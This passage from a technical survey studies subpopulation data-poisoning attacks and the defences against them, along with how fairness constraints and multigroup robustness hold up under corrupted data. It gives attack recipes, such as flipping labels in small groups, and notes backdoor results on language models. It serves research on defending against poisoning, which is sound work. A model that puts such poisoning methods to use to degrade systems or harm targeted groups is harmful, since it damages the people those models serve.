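The best-known results come from the most vulnerable clusters. On CIFAR-10, 126 added images, about 0.5% of the training set, raised the error on one cluster by 74 percentage points. On UTKFace, a set of face photographs that the model had to classify by gender, 29 added images raised the error on one cluster by 50 points. These clusters are the worst of about 100, and a cluster of that size has only a few dozen test images, so the averages over the five worst clusters are more informative. The figures below are for α = 1, in percentage points:

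| Data | Small model, target | Small model, collateral | Large model, target | Large model, collateral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32.7 | 1.4 | 61.6 | 1.3 |
| UTKFace | 13.2 | 0.3 | 38.5 | 2.9 |
| IMDB film reviews | 2.9 | −0.3 | 12.9 | 0.5 |
| UCI Adult (census records) | 34.3 | 1.4 | – | – |

ClusterMatch usually did more damage than FeatureMatch. At α = 2, the five worst groups on UCI Adult lost an average of 36.7 points with ClusterMatch and 19.5 with FeatureMatch. Clusters based on the network's last layer were also easier to attack than clusters based on raw pixels, presumably because a model's predictions are easiest to change on inputs that it represents as similar. The attacker benefits from knowing the victim's architecture. When Jagielski and colleagues built the clusters with a different network, target damage on the large CIFAR-10 model fell to about 16 points.

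FeatureMatch matters more for fairness because an attacker can use it to target recognisable groups of people. On UCI Adult, accuracy for Black women whose education ended with high school fell from 91.4% to 76.7%. On UTKFace, accuracy for one age group of people classed as Latino or Middle Eastern fell from 100% to 60%, although the model was given only pixels, not the annotations.

### Learners that decide group by group

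Jagielski and colleagues also prove that some learners cannot resist this attack. They assume that the population consists of k disjoint groups, that the learner has access to each input's group, and that there are two labels. The learner is locally dependent, meaning that its prediction for a group depends only on the training labels in that group. It also minimises training errors, so it predicts the majority training label in each group.

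The adversary finds the group with the fewest training examples and inserts a copy of each of those examples with the opposite label. The learner then cannot tell from the data which labels are genuine. The smallest of k groups has at most n/k of the n training examples, so the attack needs at most n/k insertions, though the adversary may need one more to break the tie between the two labels. If the smallest group makes up 1% of the population and the learner draws 1,000 examples, about 20 insertions are enough with probability above 99%.

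ERM had the same weakness on the island with 200 kinds of papaya. Nearest-neighbour methods and some overparameterised linear models, which have more parameters than training examples, share it. Some experiments support the conjecture that large neural networks do too. In those experiments, no group fell to 0% accuracy even when false examples outnumbered genuine ones by two to one, so these networks were not fully local. Using examples from other groups does not by itself make a learner safe, since Hu, Peale and Shen describe an attack that adds points only from outside the target group.

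In *Fragile Giants*, Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) extend the result to label flips on any group, not just the smallest. They prove that if a group's share of the population is γ, 2γn flips are enough with high probability. This bound is loose, because the group has only about γn members and flipping just over half of their labels reverses the majority. The theorem covers only learners that treat all members of a group alike. The authors expect similar behaviour from learners that come close to this, but do not prove it.

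### How existing defences fared

Jagielski and colleagues tested defences that look for unusual training examples. TRIM repeatedly trains a model and discards the examples with the highest loss. SEVER does the same with a score based on gradients. Both received the exact number of poisoned examples, which a real defender would not know.

On the two most damaged UTKFace groups at α = 2, TRIM cut the target damage from 48 points to −2 and from 31 points to 6. On another group it raised the damage from 24 points to 26. SEVER was similarly inconsistent. A small synthetic example shows how TRIM can increase the damage. The data contain three groups of 20 data points, and the attacker adds 30 false ones to one group. The model then fits the false majority in that group, so the genuine points have the higher loss and TRIM discards them.

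Two backdoor defences did no better. Activation clustering, which looks for small clusters in the network's representations, found every poisoned UTKFace image but also discarded many genuine ones, removing 25.7% of the training set in total. Target damage fell only from 22.2 to 18.8 points. Spectral signatures, which scores outliers in the same representations, found 45% of the poison, and target damage rose to 29.0 points.

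### Which groups are easiest to attack

Rose, Suya and Evans (2023), in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, looked for the causes of these differences in linear support vector machines. They measured the difficulty of an attack as the number of inserted points that makes the model misclassify at least half of the group, divided by the size of the clean dataset. Their attacker could choose features as well as labels, so it was stronger than one that can only copy examples and give them the wrong label. They tested the attack on 12,317 groups in synthetic datasets with two features.

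The separation between the two classes had the largest effect on how many points an attack had to insert. In a dataset where the classes overlapped, the displayed attacks needed insertions equal to at most 3.5% of the data. In a well-separated dataset, they needed between 5% and 36%, so the choice of subpopulation made a much larger difference.

The best predictor of difficulty was how much higher the loss on the whole clean dataset is for the best model that misclassifies the group than for the ordinary clean model. If the difference is small, the adversary can make the model misclassify the group without changing much else. Suppose the model labels papayas by a cut-off on softness. The adversary only has to move the cut-off slightly to mislabel the papayas just beyond it. Mislabelling the hardest papayas requires moving it past all the others in between, and training on the genuine examples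 there pushes it back.

With two features, a group's distance from the boundary is not enough to predict how hard it is to attack, because a line can also tilt to cut off a corner of the data. Rose and colleagues show two groups of similar size at about the same distance from the boundary, both classified perfectly before the attack. Attacking one took half as many poisoned points as attacking the other. Group size, clean accuracy and clean loss did not predict difficulty well on their own.

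The same pattern held for 2,736 groups in the UCI Adult data, where the attacker tried to make the model predict a high income for people with low incomes. Groups whose description also fitted many high earners were often easier to attack, but this did not explain all the variation. Among women in clerical jobs, attacking those listed as "Not in family" required adding points equal to 7% of the data, compared with 2% for those listed as "Unmarried". Rose and colleagues found no description in ordinary terms that generally predicted which groups were easy to attack.

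### Larger models

A linear model is harder to poison against one group when moving its boundary to misclassify that group would cause errors elsewhere. A more flexible model can bend its boundary around the group, so the remaining data constrain it less. *Fragile Giants* tests this idea in 1,626 experiments with label flips. At α = 2, when two-thirds of the labels in the group are false, average target damage was higher in the largest models than in the smallest by 89% on UCI Adult, 45% on CivilComments (online comments to classify as toxic or not), and 22% on CelebA (photographs of celebrities). At α = 1, the difference on CelebA was zero.

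Much of the effect of model size came from medium-sized groups. One group consisted of 314 non-toxic comments about Buddhism, among about 269,000 training comments. Flipping about 209 of their labels lowered accuracy on this group by 2 points for BERT Tiny and by 82 points for the larger BERT Medium. For the largest groups, model size made almost no difference, because there were enough flips to change the predictions of even a small, less flexible model. Accuracy on the smallest groups fell only slightly in any model, by an average of 4 points on CivilComments and 9 on CelebA. The suggested explanation is that models do not generalise from so few examples to the whole group.

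Rose and colleagues found that group size hardly mattered, but they measured the amount of poison differently. They compare the number of insertions with the size of the whole dataset. Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues scale the attack to the group, so a group ten times as large receives ten times as many flips. A large group can therefore suffer more damage at a given α even if attacking it takes no fewer poisoned points.

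Attacks may also do more damage when the model can easily recognise the group. For groups that make up about 3% of the training set, the largest models lost up to 80 points on UCI Adult, which lists the defining features explicitly, but only about 25 on CelebA, where the model has to infer age or hair colour from pixels.

For other kinds of poisoning, the evidence on model size is mixed. Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues cite two studies that found larger models generally more vulnerable to backdoors, but Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor worked about equally well at every size. Graf and colleagues planted comments that favoured one of two rival names and found a roughly constant effect on models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. After the models had learned to follow instructions, the smallest kept about 40% of the effect and the largest less than 15%.

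### Methods that amplify minorities also amplify poison

Ordinary training often produces models that perform poorly on rare groups. In Waterbirds, a standard set of bird photographs, most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land, so a model can classify most images correctly from the background alone. Such a model fails on waterbirds on land, which make up about 1% of the training images. Researchers measure this by worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any group.

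If the training examples have no group labels, the learner has to guess which group each one belongs to. *Just Train Twice* (JTT, 2021) trains a first model and collects the training examples it gets wrong. It then trains a second model on data in which those examples appear many times. Examples from rare groups are often among the errors, so they have more weight in the second model's training.

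The errors also include poisoned examples. In *Like Oil and Water*, Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025) poisoned 1 or 2% of the training data and recorded which examples JTT amplified. JTT selected at least 98% of the poison, about 95% of the rarest group and at most 10% of the common groups. To isolate the effect of amplifying the poison, they also ran a version where they manually removed it from the set to be amplified but left it in the training data.

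The largest effect came from a backdoor on CelebA, where the model had to recognise blond hair. The attack succeeded on 0.3% of test images without amplifying the poison and on 97.7% with amplification. On Waterbirds, amplification raised the success rate of the same kind of backdoor from 0.5% to only 20.4%. For an attack on a subpopulation of Waterbirds, it raised the relative loss of accuracy in the target group from 0.8% to 31.4%.

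JTT can still be worth using when there is little poison. Against a subpopulation attack on CelebA, the comparison with ordinary training was:

| Poisoned share | Attack success, ordinary training | Attack success, JTT | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary training | Worst-group accuracy, JTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.1% | 6.3% | 41.1% | 83.3% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 14.1% | 45.0% | 77.9% |
| 2% | 0.3% | 46.8% | 45.6% | 48.2% |

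With 2% poison, JTT made the attack far more successful and almost lost its advantage for the worst group.

### Defences that remove poison also remove minorities

EPIc is a defence that repeatedly discards training examples whose gradients are isolated from the rest. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues found that it removed nearly all the poison but also most of the rarest group. On a random tenth of CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 40.5% when they used EPIc as designed and 54.8% when they exempted rare groups from removal. Overall accuracy was about 94% in both cases, so measuring it alone would not have revealed the problem.

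This drop is the largest they report for EPIc. On the full CelebA dataset, worst-group accuracy fell only from 45.9% to 43.6%, which is less than the variation between runs. The evidence is stronger in federated learning, where many users train a shared model by sending in updates instead of data. Taking the median of the users' updates, a common protection against malicious ones, lowered worst-group accuracy by 23.7 points but left overall accuracy almost unchanged.

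Combining the two kinds of method did not solve the problem. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues barred JTT from amplifying anything that EPIc had flagged. They could bring a backdoor's success rate on Waterbirds below 1% only by losing more than 35 points of worst-group accuracy. With a perfect poison detector, the success rate would have stayed below 1% and worst-group accuracy above 80%.

### Why high loss cannot tell them apart

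Both kinds of method single out examples that are hard for the model to learn. JTT treats this difficulty as a sign of a neglected group, while EPIc treats it as a sign of poison. The heuristic remains common. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) describes defences that search for small clusters with a particular label, or for anomalous losses and gradients.

*Like Oil and Water* proves a limit on this heuristic for problems with two labels and one binary background attribute. The attacker takes examples from the group that the first model finds easiest and reverses their labels. Suppose the model gives the true label an average probability of 95% on that group, and so gives the false label 5%. The proof assumes that the false label's average probability on every group is lower than the true label's average on the easiest group, here 95%. The true label then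 averages above 5% on every genuine group, so the poison is harder to learn than even the rarest genuine group.

To extend the result from averages to individual examples, the theorem also assumes that the model's probabilities have the same variance for the poison and the genuine group, and that the two are independent. Suppose the averages are 5% for the poison and 45% for a minority. A random poisoned example then has a higher loss than a random minority example at least 90% of the time, if the standard deviation is at most about 4.7 percentage points. So if a loss threshold is low enough that most of the minority lies above it, most of the poison does too.

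The theorem leaves open some uses of the loss. Under its assumptions, the poisoned examples have the highest losses, so a learner could in principle discard them and amplify the examples with the next-highest losses. But the learner would have to know where the poison ends, and the assumptions may fail. When the attacker took its CelebA examples from blond men, the group the model found hardest, the backdoor succeeded only 0.1% of the time.

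Random labelling errors cause a similar problem. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) finds that JTT mainly amplifies mislabelled points when labels are noisy, and proposes amplifying only groups that simple features can identify. This avoids amplifying scattered errors, but it may still amplify the false labels in a subpopulation attack, because the attack concentrates them in such a group.

A more promising approach uses a small trusted dataset with group labels. In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026), Jo, Kim and colleagues give more weight to training examples that resemble trusted examples with the same label, mostly from rare groups. The weights do not depend on the loss, and the method improves worst-group accuracy even when the errors are concentrated in minority groups. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation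 Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) also uses a small group-labelled set to choose the weights, and reports little loss of worst-group accuracy under label noise. Both papers test random errors, not errors that an adversary has chosen to defeat the method.

Jagielski and colleagues likewise suggest a diverse, carefully annotated validation set as a way around their impossibility result, which covers only defences without human input. Whoever assembles this set has to know in advance which groups an attacker might choose. This is feasible for groups defined by race or sex, but much harder for a cluster that an attacker has found in a neural network's representations of the data.

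## Fairness constraints learned from corrupted data

A lender that knows in advance which groups it wants to protect can train its model under a fairness constraint, which requires some rate to be about the same in every group. The lender can check this only on its training data, so an adversary who corrupts the data can make a fair model look unfair. The lender may then do damage by correcting a difference that does not exist.

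### Demographic parity and equal opportunity

Demographic parity requires a model to make positive predictions at the same rate in every group. Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates, where the true positive rate is the share of people with label 1 for whom the model predicts 1. Suppose the label 1 means that an applicant would repay a loan:

| Group | Applicants | Would repay | Approved | Approved and would repay | Approval rate | True positive rate |
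|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 600 | 500 | 480 | 50% | 80% |
| B | 100 | 40 | 50 | 24 | 50% | 60% |

The lender approves half of each group, so demographic parity holds exactly. But it approves 80% of the reliable applicants in A and 60% of those in B, an equal-opportunity gap of 20 percentage points. A stricter constraint, equalized odds, also requires equal false positive rates. The lender's false positive rates are 5% in A (20 of 400) and 43% in B (26 of 60).

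### Why small groups are exposed

Suppose a group makes up 500 of 10,000 records (5%) and an adversary can replace 100 records (1% of all the data). If the adversary replaces 100 of the group's records with false records that also belong to the group, a fifth of the group's data is false.

Under malicious noise, the adversary can replace only randomly chosen records, so about 495 of the group's 500 genuine members remain. The adversary can turn all 100 of its records into false members, which then make up 17% of the group. A rule that approves half of the genuine members can then appear to approve anywhere from 42% to 58% of the group. If the adversary put the same 100 records among the other 9,500 people, their apparent approval rate would move by only about half a percentage point.

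Equal opportunity is more vulnerable to corruption because it depends only on group members with label 1. If half of the small group would repay, there are about 248 such records after the random replacements, and 100 false ones would make up 29% of the total.

### Lower bounds on error and unfairness

Konstantinov and Lampert (2021), in *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, prove that no learner can avoid this problem for every hypothesis class, however much data it has. Let r be the smaller group's share of the population and η the malicious noise rate. For some class and distribution, the adversary can force both of the following with probability at least one half, compared with the best rule in the class:

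- extra error of at least min{η/(1 − η), 2r(1 − r)}
- an extra demographic-parity gap of at least min{η/(2r(1 − r)(1 − η)), 1}.

With η = 1%, the extra error is about one percentage point for any r above roughly 0.5%. The extra gap is 2 points if the groups are equally large, 11 if r is 5%, and 51 if r is 1%. For equal opportunity, the extra gap is of order η divided by the share of the population that is in the small group and has label 1.

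The proof uses two populations that the adversary can make indistinguishable. With r = 5% and η = 1%, about 94.5% of applicants in both populations are majority members who would repay, and 4.5% are minority members who would not. The rest are of two rare kinds, A and B, each about 0.5%. In the first population, kind A consists of minority members who would repay and kind B of majority members who would not. In the second population, the two are swapped. The class contains two rules, each perfect on one population. The adversary inserts rare applicants with the group and label they would have in the other population, so both populations produce the same data.

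A learner that picks the wrong rule mislabels both rare kinds, for an error of 1%. It approves every majority applicant and no minority applicants, a gap of 100 points. But the right rule has a gap of 89 points, because it approves only 10% of the minority. The theorem is therefore about how much more unfair the learner is than the best available rule, which may itself be very unfair. If the class also contained "reject everyone", the learner could reach a gap of zero, though with an error of about 95%.

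In another construction, the adversary forces an extra parity gap of η/(2r), or 10 points in this example, while the learner's accuracy remains the best possible in the class. Attacks on ordinary models have had a similar effect in experiments. For example, *Adversarial Bias* (Chan and Tong, 2025) inserts points that increase unfairness with little loss of accuracy.

Konstantinov and Lampert also give learners whose guarantees match the lower bounds up to constant factors, but the constants are large. With η = 1% and r = 5%, the upper bound on the extra parity gap exceeds 100 points and so guarantees nothing. Their lower bounds also apply to nasty noise.

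### What randomised classifiers can repair

Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise*, reach a more optimistic conclusion about accuracy. Their learner is given each person's group, may randomise some decisions, and must satisfy the fairness constraint exactly on the corrupted data. They compare its error on clean data with that of the best fair rule in H.

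Suppose the best fair rule approves half of each group, and the adversary adds 100 false members to the 5% group, all of whom this rule rejects. The rule's apparent approval rate in that group falls to 42%, so it no longer seems fair. If the only other rules in H are "approve everyone" and "reject everyone", a deterministic learner must choose one of them, and its error may rise to 50%.

A randomised learner can keep the original rule and approve 14% of the small group's rejected applicants at random. This restores the apparent approval rate to 50%. It changes the decision for about 7% of the group, or 0.36% of the population, so accuracy falls by at most 0.36 points.

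The loss of accuracy stays small because the effects of group size cancel. The adversary can shift the apparent approval rate of a group with share r by at most about η/r, but correcting the shift changes decisions only in that group. The total share of changed decisions is therefore of order η, and Blum and colleagues bound it by 2η/(1 − η) for two groups. Without knowing the best fair rule, the learner can choose the randomised rule with the lowest training error among those that appear fair, and its loss of accuracy is still of order η.

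Randomisation can lower the error of a fair classifier even when the data are clean. *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (2024) gives an example in which the only deterministic rules that satisfy demographic parity are the two constant ones, each with an error of 1/2, while a randomised rule achieves an error of 3/8.

This does not refute the lower bound on unfairness, because a rule that looks fair on corrupted data can be unfair on clean data. In the loan example, the randomised rule approves 57% of the small group and 50% of the large one on clean data. Randomisation also does not remove the extra gap in Konstantinov and Lampert's construction, where a learner that follows each of the two rules half the time still has an extra gap of about 5 points in either population.

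Blum and colleagues describe the earlier paper's result as a constant loss of accuracy, but the theorem in that paper gives a loss of order η. A constant loss can occur when a deterministic learner must satisfy the constraint exactly on the corrupted data, as in the example with three rules.

### Why equal opportunity costs more

For equal opportunity, the optimal loss of accuracy is of order √η, even with randomisation. The lower bound uses a group that makes up √η of the population, or 10% when η = 1%. Half of the applicants in each group would repay, and the features perfectly separate them from those who would not, so a perfect rule exists and is fair.

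The adversary adds unreliable-looking members of the small group with the label "would repay". These make up 1% of all the data but 17% of the small group's apparent repayers. The learner now has two basic options:

- It can approve everyone in the small group, which equalises the apparent true positive rates at 100%. The unreliable half of the group then receives wrong decisions, an error of 5% of the population.
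- It can continue to reject unreliable-looking applicants, which leaves the small group's apparent true positive rate at 83%. To match it, the learner must reject 17% of the large group's reliable applicants, an error of 7.6%.

Mixing the options cannot bring the error below 5%. Under demographic parity, the learner could correct the rate by changing any decisions in the group. Here it has to change decisions on people labelled 1, but it can't identify which of those labels are false.

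An attack on a much smaller group would do less harm, because the learner could give up accuracy in that group without losing much overall. In a much larger group, the adversary could not move the true positive rate as far. For a group with share r, the loss from giving up accuracy in the group is of order r, and the loss from the shift in the true positive rate is of order η/r. The two balance at r = √η. The matching upper bound assumes that a fixed share of each group has label 1.

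Equalized odds can reduce accuracy far more. If the small group makes up 1% of the population, an adversary with η = 1% can use Jagielski and colleagues' attack, adding a copy of each member with the opposite label. On the corrupted data, any rule's true positive rate for the small group then equals its false positive rate. The constraint forces these two rates to be equal for the large group too. If half of the large group would repay, the learner gets half of its decisions about that group wrong, although the adversary has added nothing to it.

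| Constraint | What it requires | Optimal accuracy loss |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Equal rates of positive predictions | Order η |
| Equal opportunity | Equal true positive rates | Order √η |
| Equalized odds | Equal true and false positive rates | Constant |
| Predictive parity | Equal shares of positive predictions that are correct | Constant |
| Calibration | Predicted probabilities that match frequencies in each group | At most order η |

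Requiring calibration does little harm because the learner can adjust its probabilities in each group separately, so corrupted data in one group does not force it to change the probabilities in the other.

*Beyond Blackwell* (2026) finds that equalized odds has the same weakness even when no adversary can insert examples. If label noise is independent of group, a rule that follows the noisy label still satisfies equalized odds, but if the same total amount of noise is all in one group, the only rules that satisfy the constraint ignore the data and give everyone the same chance of approval.

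### When group membership is wrong

An adversary can also attack a fairness constraint by changing only the data on group membership. In *Fair Classification with Adversarial Perturbations*, Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2021) let the adversary inspect the whole sample and change the recorded group of any ηn of its n people, but not their features or outcomes. This model covers applicants who misreport their race and errors by software that guesses it.

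They measure fairness by the lowest group rate divided by the highest, and require this ratio to be at least τ. For approval rates, τ = 0.8 means that no group's rate may be below 80% of another's. The ratio is easy to manipulate when the model approves few people. Suppose a model approves 10 of 2,000 applicants in group B and 240 of 8,000 in group A, which gives a ratio of 0.17. If the adversary records 40 of the approved A applicants as members of B, which changes only 0.4% of the records, the approval rates become 2.45% in B and 2.51% in A, and the ratio rises to 0.98.

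Celis and colleagues therefore exclude rules that approve too few members of any group. They assume that the best fair rule approves enough members of each group to make up at least a share λ of the population. If the smallest group is 20% of the population and this rule approves half of it, λ can be 10%. The learner then minimises training error over rules that meet a slightly relaxed fairness requirement. The approved members of each recorded group must also make up at least about λ − η of the data. In the example, this minimum would be 960 people, so the learner would reject the manipulated rule, which approves only 50 people in B.

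With enough data, the resulting error is at most about 2η above that of the best fair rule, and the fairness ratio is at least about

τ − 8ητ/(λ − 2η).

With τ = 0.8, λ = 10% and η = 0.1%, this guarantees a ratio of 0.73. With η = 1%, it guarantees only a ratio of zero. In general, the guarantee is useful only if λ is more than ten times η, so a group that makes up 5% of the data and has a 50% approval rate requires η to be below 0.25%.

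No method can improve much on the dependence on η/λ. Celis and colleagues prove that, for sufficiently rich hypothesis classes and small η and λ, a learner that keeps the loss of fairness below roughly η/(10λ) must incur nearly 25 percentage points of extra error in some cases. Without a lower limit on λ, no learner can guarantee both useful accuracy and fairness, however small η is. Their upper bounds also hold under nasty noise.

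### Recent tests with corrupted groups and labels

Even random errors in group labels can cancel the benefit of a fairness method. *FairSplit* (2026) trains a classifier on CelebA photographs to reduce the demographic-parity gap. The gap was 18.3 points with correct group labels, 28.3 when each label was flipped with probability 10%, and 53.1 at 30%. Without any fairness method, it was 52.8. Predictive performance rose from 80.4 to 85.5 as the labels became noisier, so someone monitoring only performance would have mistaken the failure for an improvement.

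Random errors also harm small groups most. *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) tests on census data with race groups of 85%, 10% and 5%, and changes the recorded group of 20% of the training examples. If each changed record is equally likely to move to either of the other groups, about 70% of the people recorded in the smallest group belong to another group.

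Wrong labels within a group can harm fairness more than missing data. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) flips positive labels in a disadvantaged group and finds that this affects equal opportunity more than under-representing the group does. When 20% of the positive labels were flipped, leaving the group out of the training set gave fairer results than including it.

Defences that look for unusually unfair contributors have trouble when everyone's data are unfair. In *Fairis* (2026), several participants train a shared model, and one deliberately makes its contribution unfair. On Taiwanese credit data, the defence cut the attacker's weight by 77%, but the model was no fairer for honest participants. On the UCI Adult data, the honest participants were so unfair that the attacker did not stand out.

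### The gap between groups and the shift within each group

Corruption can have a large effect on a model even when the demographic-parity gap is small. If a model approves 50% of each group after training on clean data and 10% of each after training on corrupted data, the gap is zero both times. Multigroup robustness, as Hu and colleagues define it, instead limits how much corruption can change each group's mean prediction.

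A limit on each group's shift also limits the change in the parity gap. If the approval rate moves by at most 3 points in one group and 5 in the other, the gap can change by at most 8. This kind of guarantee limits only the change, so a large initial gap may remain large.

It does not limit the change in the equal-opportunity gap, because a model can approve the same number of people in a group but choose different ones. In the attack on equalized odds, the learner could approve everyone with probability one half. The large group's approval rate would stay at 50%, but its true positive rate would fall from 100% to 50%.

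## Multigroup robustness

A budget for the whole dataset treats 20 false records in one group the same as 20 spread across all groups. Hu and colleagues therefore let the adversary change any amount of data, and their bound on the damage to each group depends on how much of that group's own data has changed. They are concerned that members of one group might alter their own records and so change the outcomes for another group.

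A learner is multigroup robust if corruption changes each group's mean prediction by no more than the amount of corruption inside that group, plus a small tolerance. This must hold for every group in a collection 𝒞 chosen before training, and the groups may overlap.

### The definition

Let p be the predictor that a deterministic learner returns after training on the clean dataset S, and p' the one it returns after training on the corrupted dataset S'. Each gives every input x a number between 0 and 1, which we can read as the probability that the label is 1. For every group C in 𝒞, the definition requires

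|E[(p(x) − p'(x)) · 1[x ∈ C]]| ≤ dist_C(S, S') + ε.

The expectation is over a fresh input x from the clean population. The factor 1[x ∈ C] is 1 for members of C and 0 for everyone else, so the left-hand side is the shift in the group's mean prediction multiplied by the group's share of the population. The group-restricted distance is

dist_C(S, S') = (1/n) · |Y_C − Y'_C| + (1/n) · Σ_{x ∈ C} |μ(x) − μ'(x)|,

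where Y_C and Y'_C are the numbers of members of C with label 1 in S and in S'. The second term is the symmetric difference of the members' features, ignoring their labels. Both terms are divided by n, the size of the clean dataset, even if S' has a different size.

The definition requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the n clean inputs, the inequality holds for all groups at once, for every labelling of those inputs and for every S'. The adversary can therefore inspect the whole sample before acting, and the clean labels need not come from any distribution.

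Hu and colleagues distinguish multigroup robustness from algorithmic stability and subgroup robustness. Algorithmic stability also limits how much a learner's output can change, but it usually concerns the removal of a single record. Subgroup robustness often means high accuracy on the worst-off group, wherever the errors come from.

### What each edit costs

The table gives the distance that a single edit adds for a group C:

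| Edit | Change in positive labels | Change in features | dist_C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a member's label | 1 | 0 | 1/n |
| Insert or delete a negative member | 0 | 1 | 1/n |
| Insert or delete a positive member | 1 | 1 | 2/n |
| Change a member's features within the group | 0 | 2 | 2/n |
| Any edit outside C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A false entry for race or age can move a record from one group to another. If the record is positive, the move counts for 2/n in both the group it leaves and the group it joins.

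An added positive counts twice as much as an added negative only because the labels are coded as 1 and 0. Swapping the codes would swap the two weights, but the shift in the mean prediction would stay the same size. For a learner that treats the two labels symmetrically, one added positive can therefore shift the left-hand side by at most 1/n + ε, so the definition is looser than it needs to be.

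The guarantee is weak against heavy poisoning within a group. At α = 1, the attack from Jagielski and colleagues adds as many false members as the group has genuine ones, so the features term alone equals the group's share of the sample. Since the left-hand side can't exceed the group's share of the population, the bound is vacuous or nearly vacuous.

### Flips that cancel

The distance dist_C is not a metric, because it can be zero between different datasets. For example, if the adversary flips one label in C from 0 to 1 and another from 1 to 0, the features and the number of positive labels stay the same, so dist_C is zero. It is also zero when two datasets differ only outside C. If the two datasets have different sizes, dist_C isn't symmetric either, because exchanging S and S' changes the divisor from n to m.

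This is not a defect in a guarantee about means, because the distance is on the right-hand side of the inequality, where a smaller value makes the guarantee stronger. If the adversary flips ten labels in each direction among 1,000 records, counting flipped labels would give a bound of 0.02 + ε, while dist_C gives ε alone. The group's average label has not changed, so its mean prediction should not change much either.

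This cancellation would be a defect in a measure of harm to individuals. Suppose the ten upward flips are all among the group's younger members and the ten downward flips are all among its older ones. The learner may then raise its predictions for the younger members and lower them for the older ones, and neither change will show in the overall mean. If 𝒞 also contains the younger members as a separate group, their distance is 0.01, and the definition limits their shift to 0.01 + ε. The same applies to the older members.

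### An example with a lender

A lender has records of 1,000 past applicants, 200 of them from its north branch. A bribed employee changes the labels of 20 north-branch applicants from "not repaid" to "repaid". The features stay the same, so the distance for the north branch is 20/1,000, or 0.02.

The left-hand side includes the branch's share of the population, which we can take to be 20%, as in the sample. Dividing by 0.2 shows that the mean prediction for north-branch applicants can move by at most 0.10 + 5ε. If the model trained on clean data gave them an average repayment probability of 60%, the model trained on corrupted data gives them an average of at most 70%, plus the 5ε tolerance.

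The collection may also contain the south branch, which shares no applicants with the north, and the applicants under 30, who come from every branch. Suppose five of the 20 false labels belong to applicants under 30:

| Group | Records | False labels | Bound | Bound per member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North branch | 200 | 20 | 0.02 + ε | 0.10 + 5ε |
| South branch | 400 | 0 | ε | 2.5ε |
| Under 30 | 250 | 5 | 0.005 + ε | 0.02 + 4ε |
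| All applicants | 1,000 | 20 | 0.02 + ε | 0.02 + ε |

An applicant under 30 from the north branch belongs to three of these groups, so all three bounds apply, but none of them limits how much that applicant's prediction can change.

### Why ERM fails

ERM violates the definition in Hu and colleagues' example with the hypotheses "always 0" and "always 1". Suppose groups A and B each make up a quarter of the population and always have the label 0, while the other half always has the label 1. A sample of 10,000 happens to contain 5,020 zeros, so ERM returns "always 0".

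The adversary flips 21 labels in A. The sample now has 5,001 ones, so ERM returns "always 1". The data on B are unchanged, so dist_B is zero, but every prediction for B has changed from right to wrong. The left-hand side for B is 0.25, while the definition allows only ε. Over the whole population, the mean prediction has moved by 1 and the distance is 0.0021.

This does not require an unlucky sample, because the definition covers every labelling of the clean inputs, including those where the two labels are almost tied and one or two flips reverse the majority.

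A learner that reacts gradually can also fail. Suppose it predicts the share of 1s in the training data for everyone. Flipping 21 labels then moves its predictions by only 0.0021. But if the adversary flips all of the roughly 2,500 labels in A, the prediction for B rises by 0.25, again without any change to the data on B. Multigroup robustness requires the learner to react gradually and to confine the effects of corruption to the corrupted group.

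### One model for each group

With a few disjoint groups, the lender could train a separate model on each. Corruption in one group then has no effect on the others, because their models never use its data. Hu and colleagues mention this as a naive solution, without a proof. It works only if each model also reacts gradually to its own data. Suppose the north branch has 101 zeros and 99 ones. If its model must be "always 0" or "always 1", flipping two zeros moves its mean prediction from 0 to 1. A model that predicts the branch's share of 1s moves by only 0.01, which is what the definition allows for two flips among 1,000 records.

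When groups overlap, separate models no longer give a clear answer. Two groups can have opposite best constant predictions, as in an example from *Group-realizable multi-group learning by minimizing empirical risk* (2026), but a person who belongs to both needs a single prediction. The number of groups also grows quickly. *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) considers groups defined by agreement on any subset of *a* attributes, so each person belongs to up to 2^*a* groups. With ten attributes, that is up to 1,024 groups per person. If the groups are all the small decision trees over a patient's features, there are too many to list.

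One could instead divide the population into regions whose members all belong to exactly the same groups, and train a model on each region. The regions are disjoint, so the conflict disappears, but each model has very little data. Sun, Chzhen and colleagues (2026) prove in *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning* that the extra error of this method can grow with the square root of the number of groups, while the extra error of a method that learns from all the data together grows only with the square root of the logarithm of that number. For 1,024 groups, the two factors are 32 and about 2.6.

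Their proof uses many equally common kinds of input, all with the same slightly more common label. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds, each with the label 1 in 55% of cases, and a sample of 10,000 examples. The full sample makes it obvious that 1 is more common. But a separate majority vote on each kind uses only about ten examples and picks the wrong label for more than a third of the kinds.

This result is about accuracy on clean data, but small regions also weaken robustness. Suppose a region is expected to have ten of the n records in the sample but by chance has only three. Flipping one of their labels changes the region's share of 1s by a third. Weighting this change by the region's true share of the population, 10/n, gives a shift of about 3.3/n from changing 1/n of the sample. An adversary who sees the sample can look for such regions and concentrate edits there.

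### A weaker adversary who shifts the distribution

Hu and colleagues also define a version for an adversary who cannot touch individual records. This adversary replaces the clean distribution D with another distribution D' over labelled examples, and chance then draws n independent examples from D'. The corrupted data are still a fair sample, though of the wrong population. The bound on the left-hand side becomes

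|Pr_D[x ∈ C, y = 1] − Pr_D'[x ∈ C, y = 1]| + Σ_{x ∈ C} |Pr_D[x] − Pr_D'[x]| + ε.

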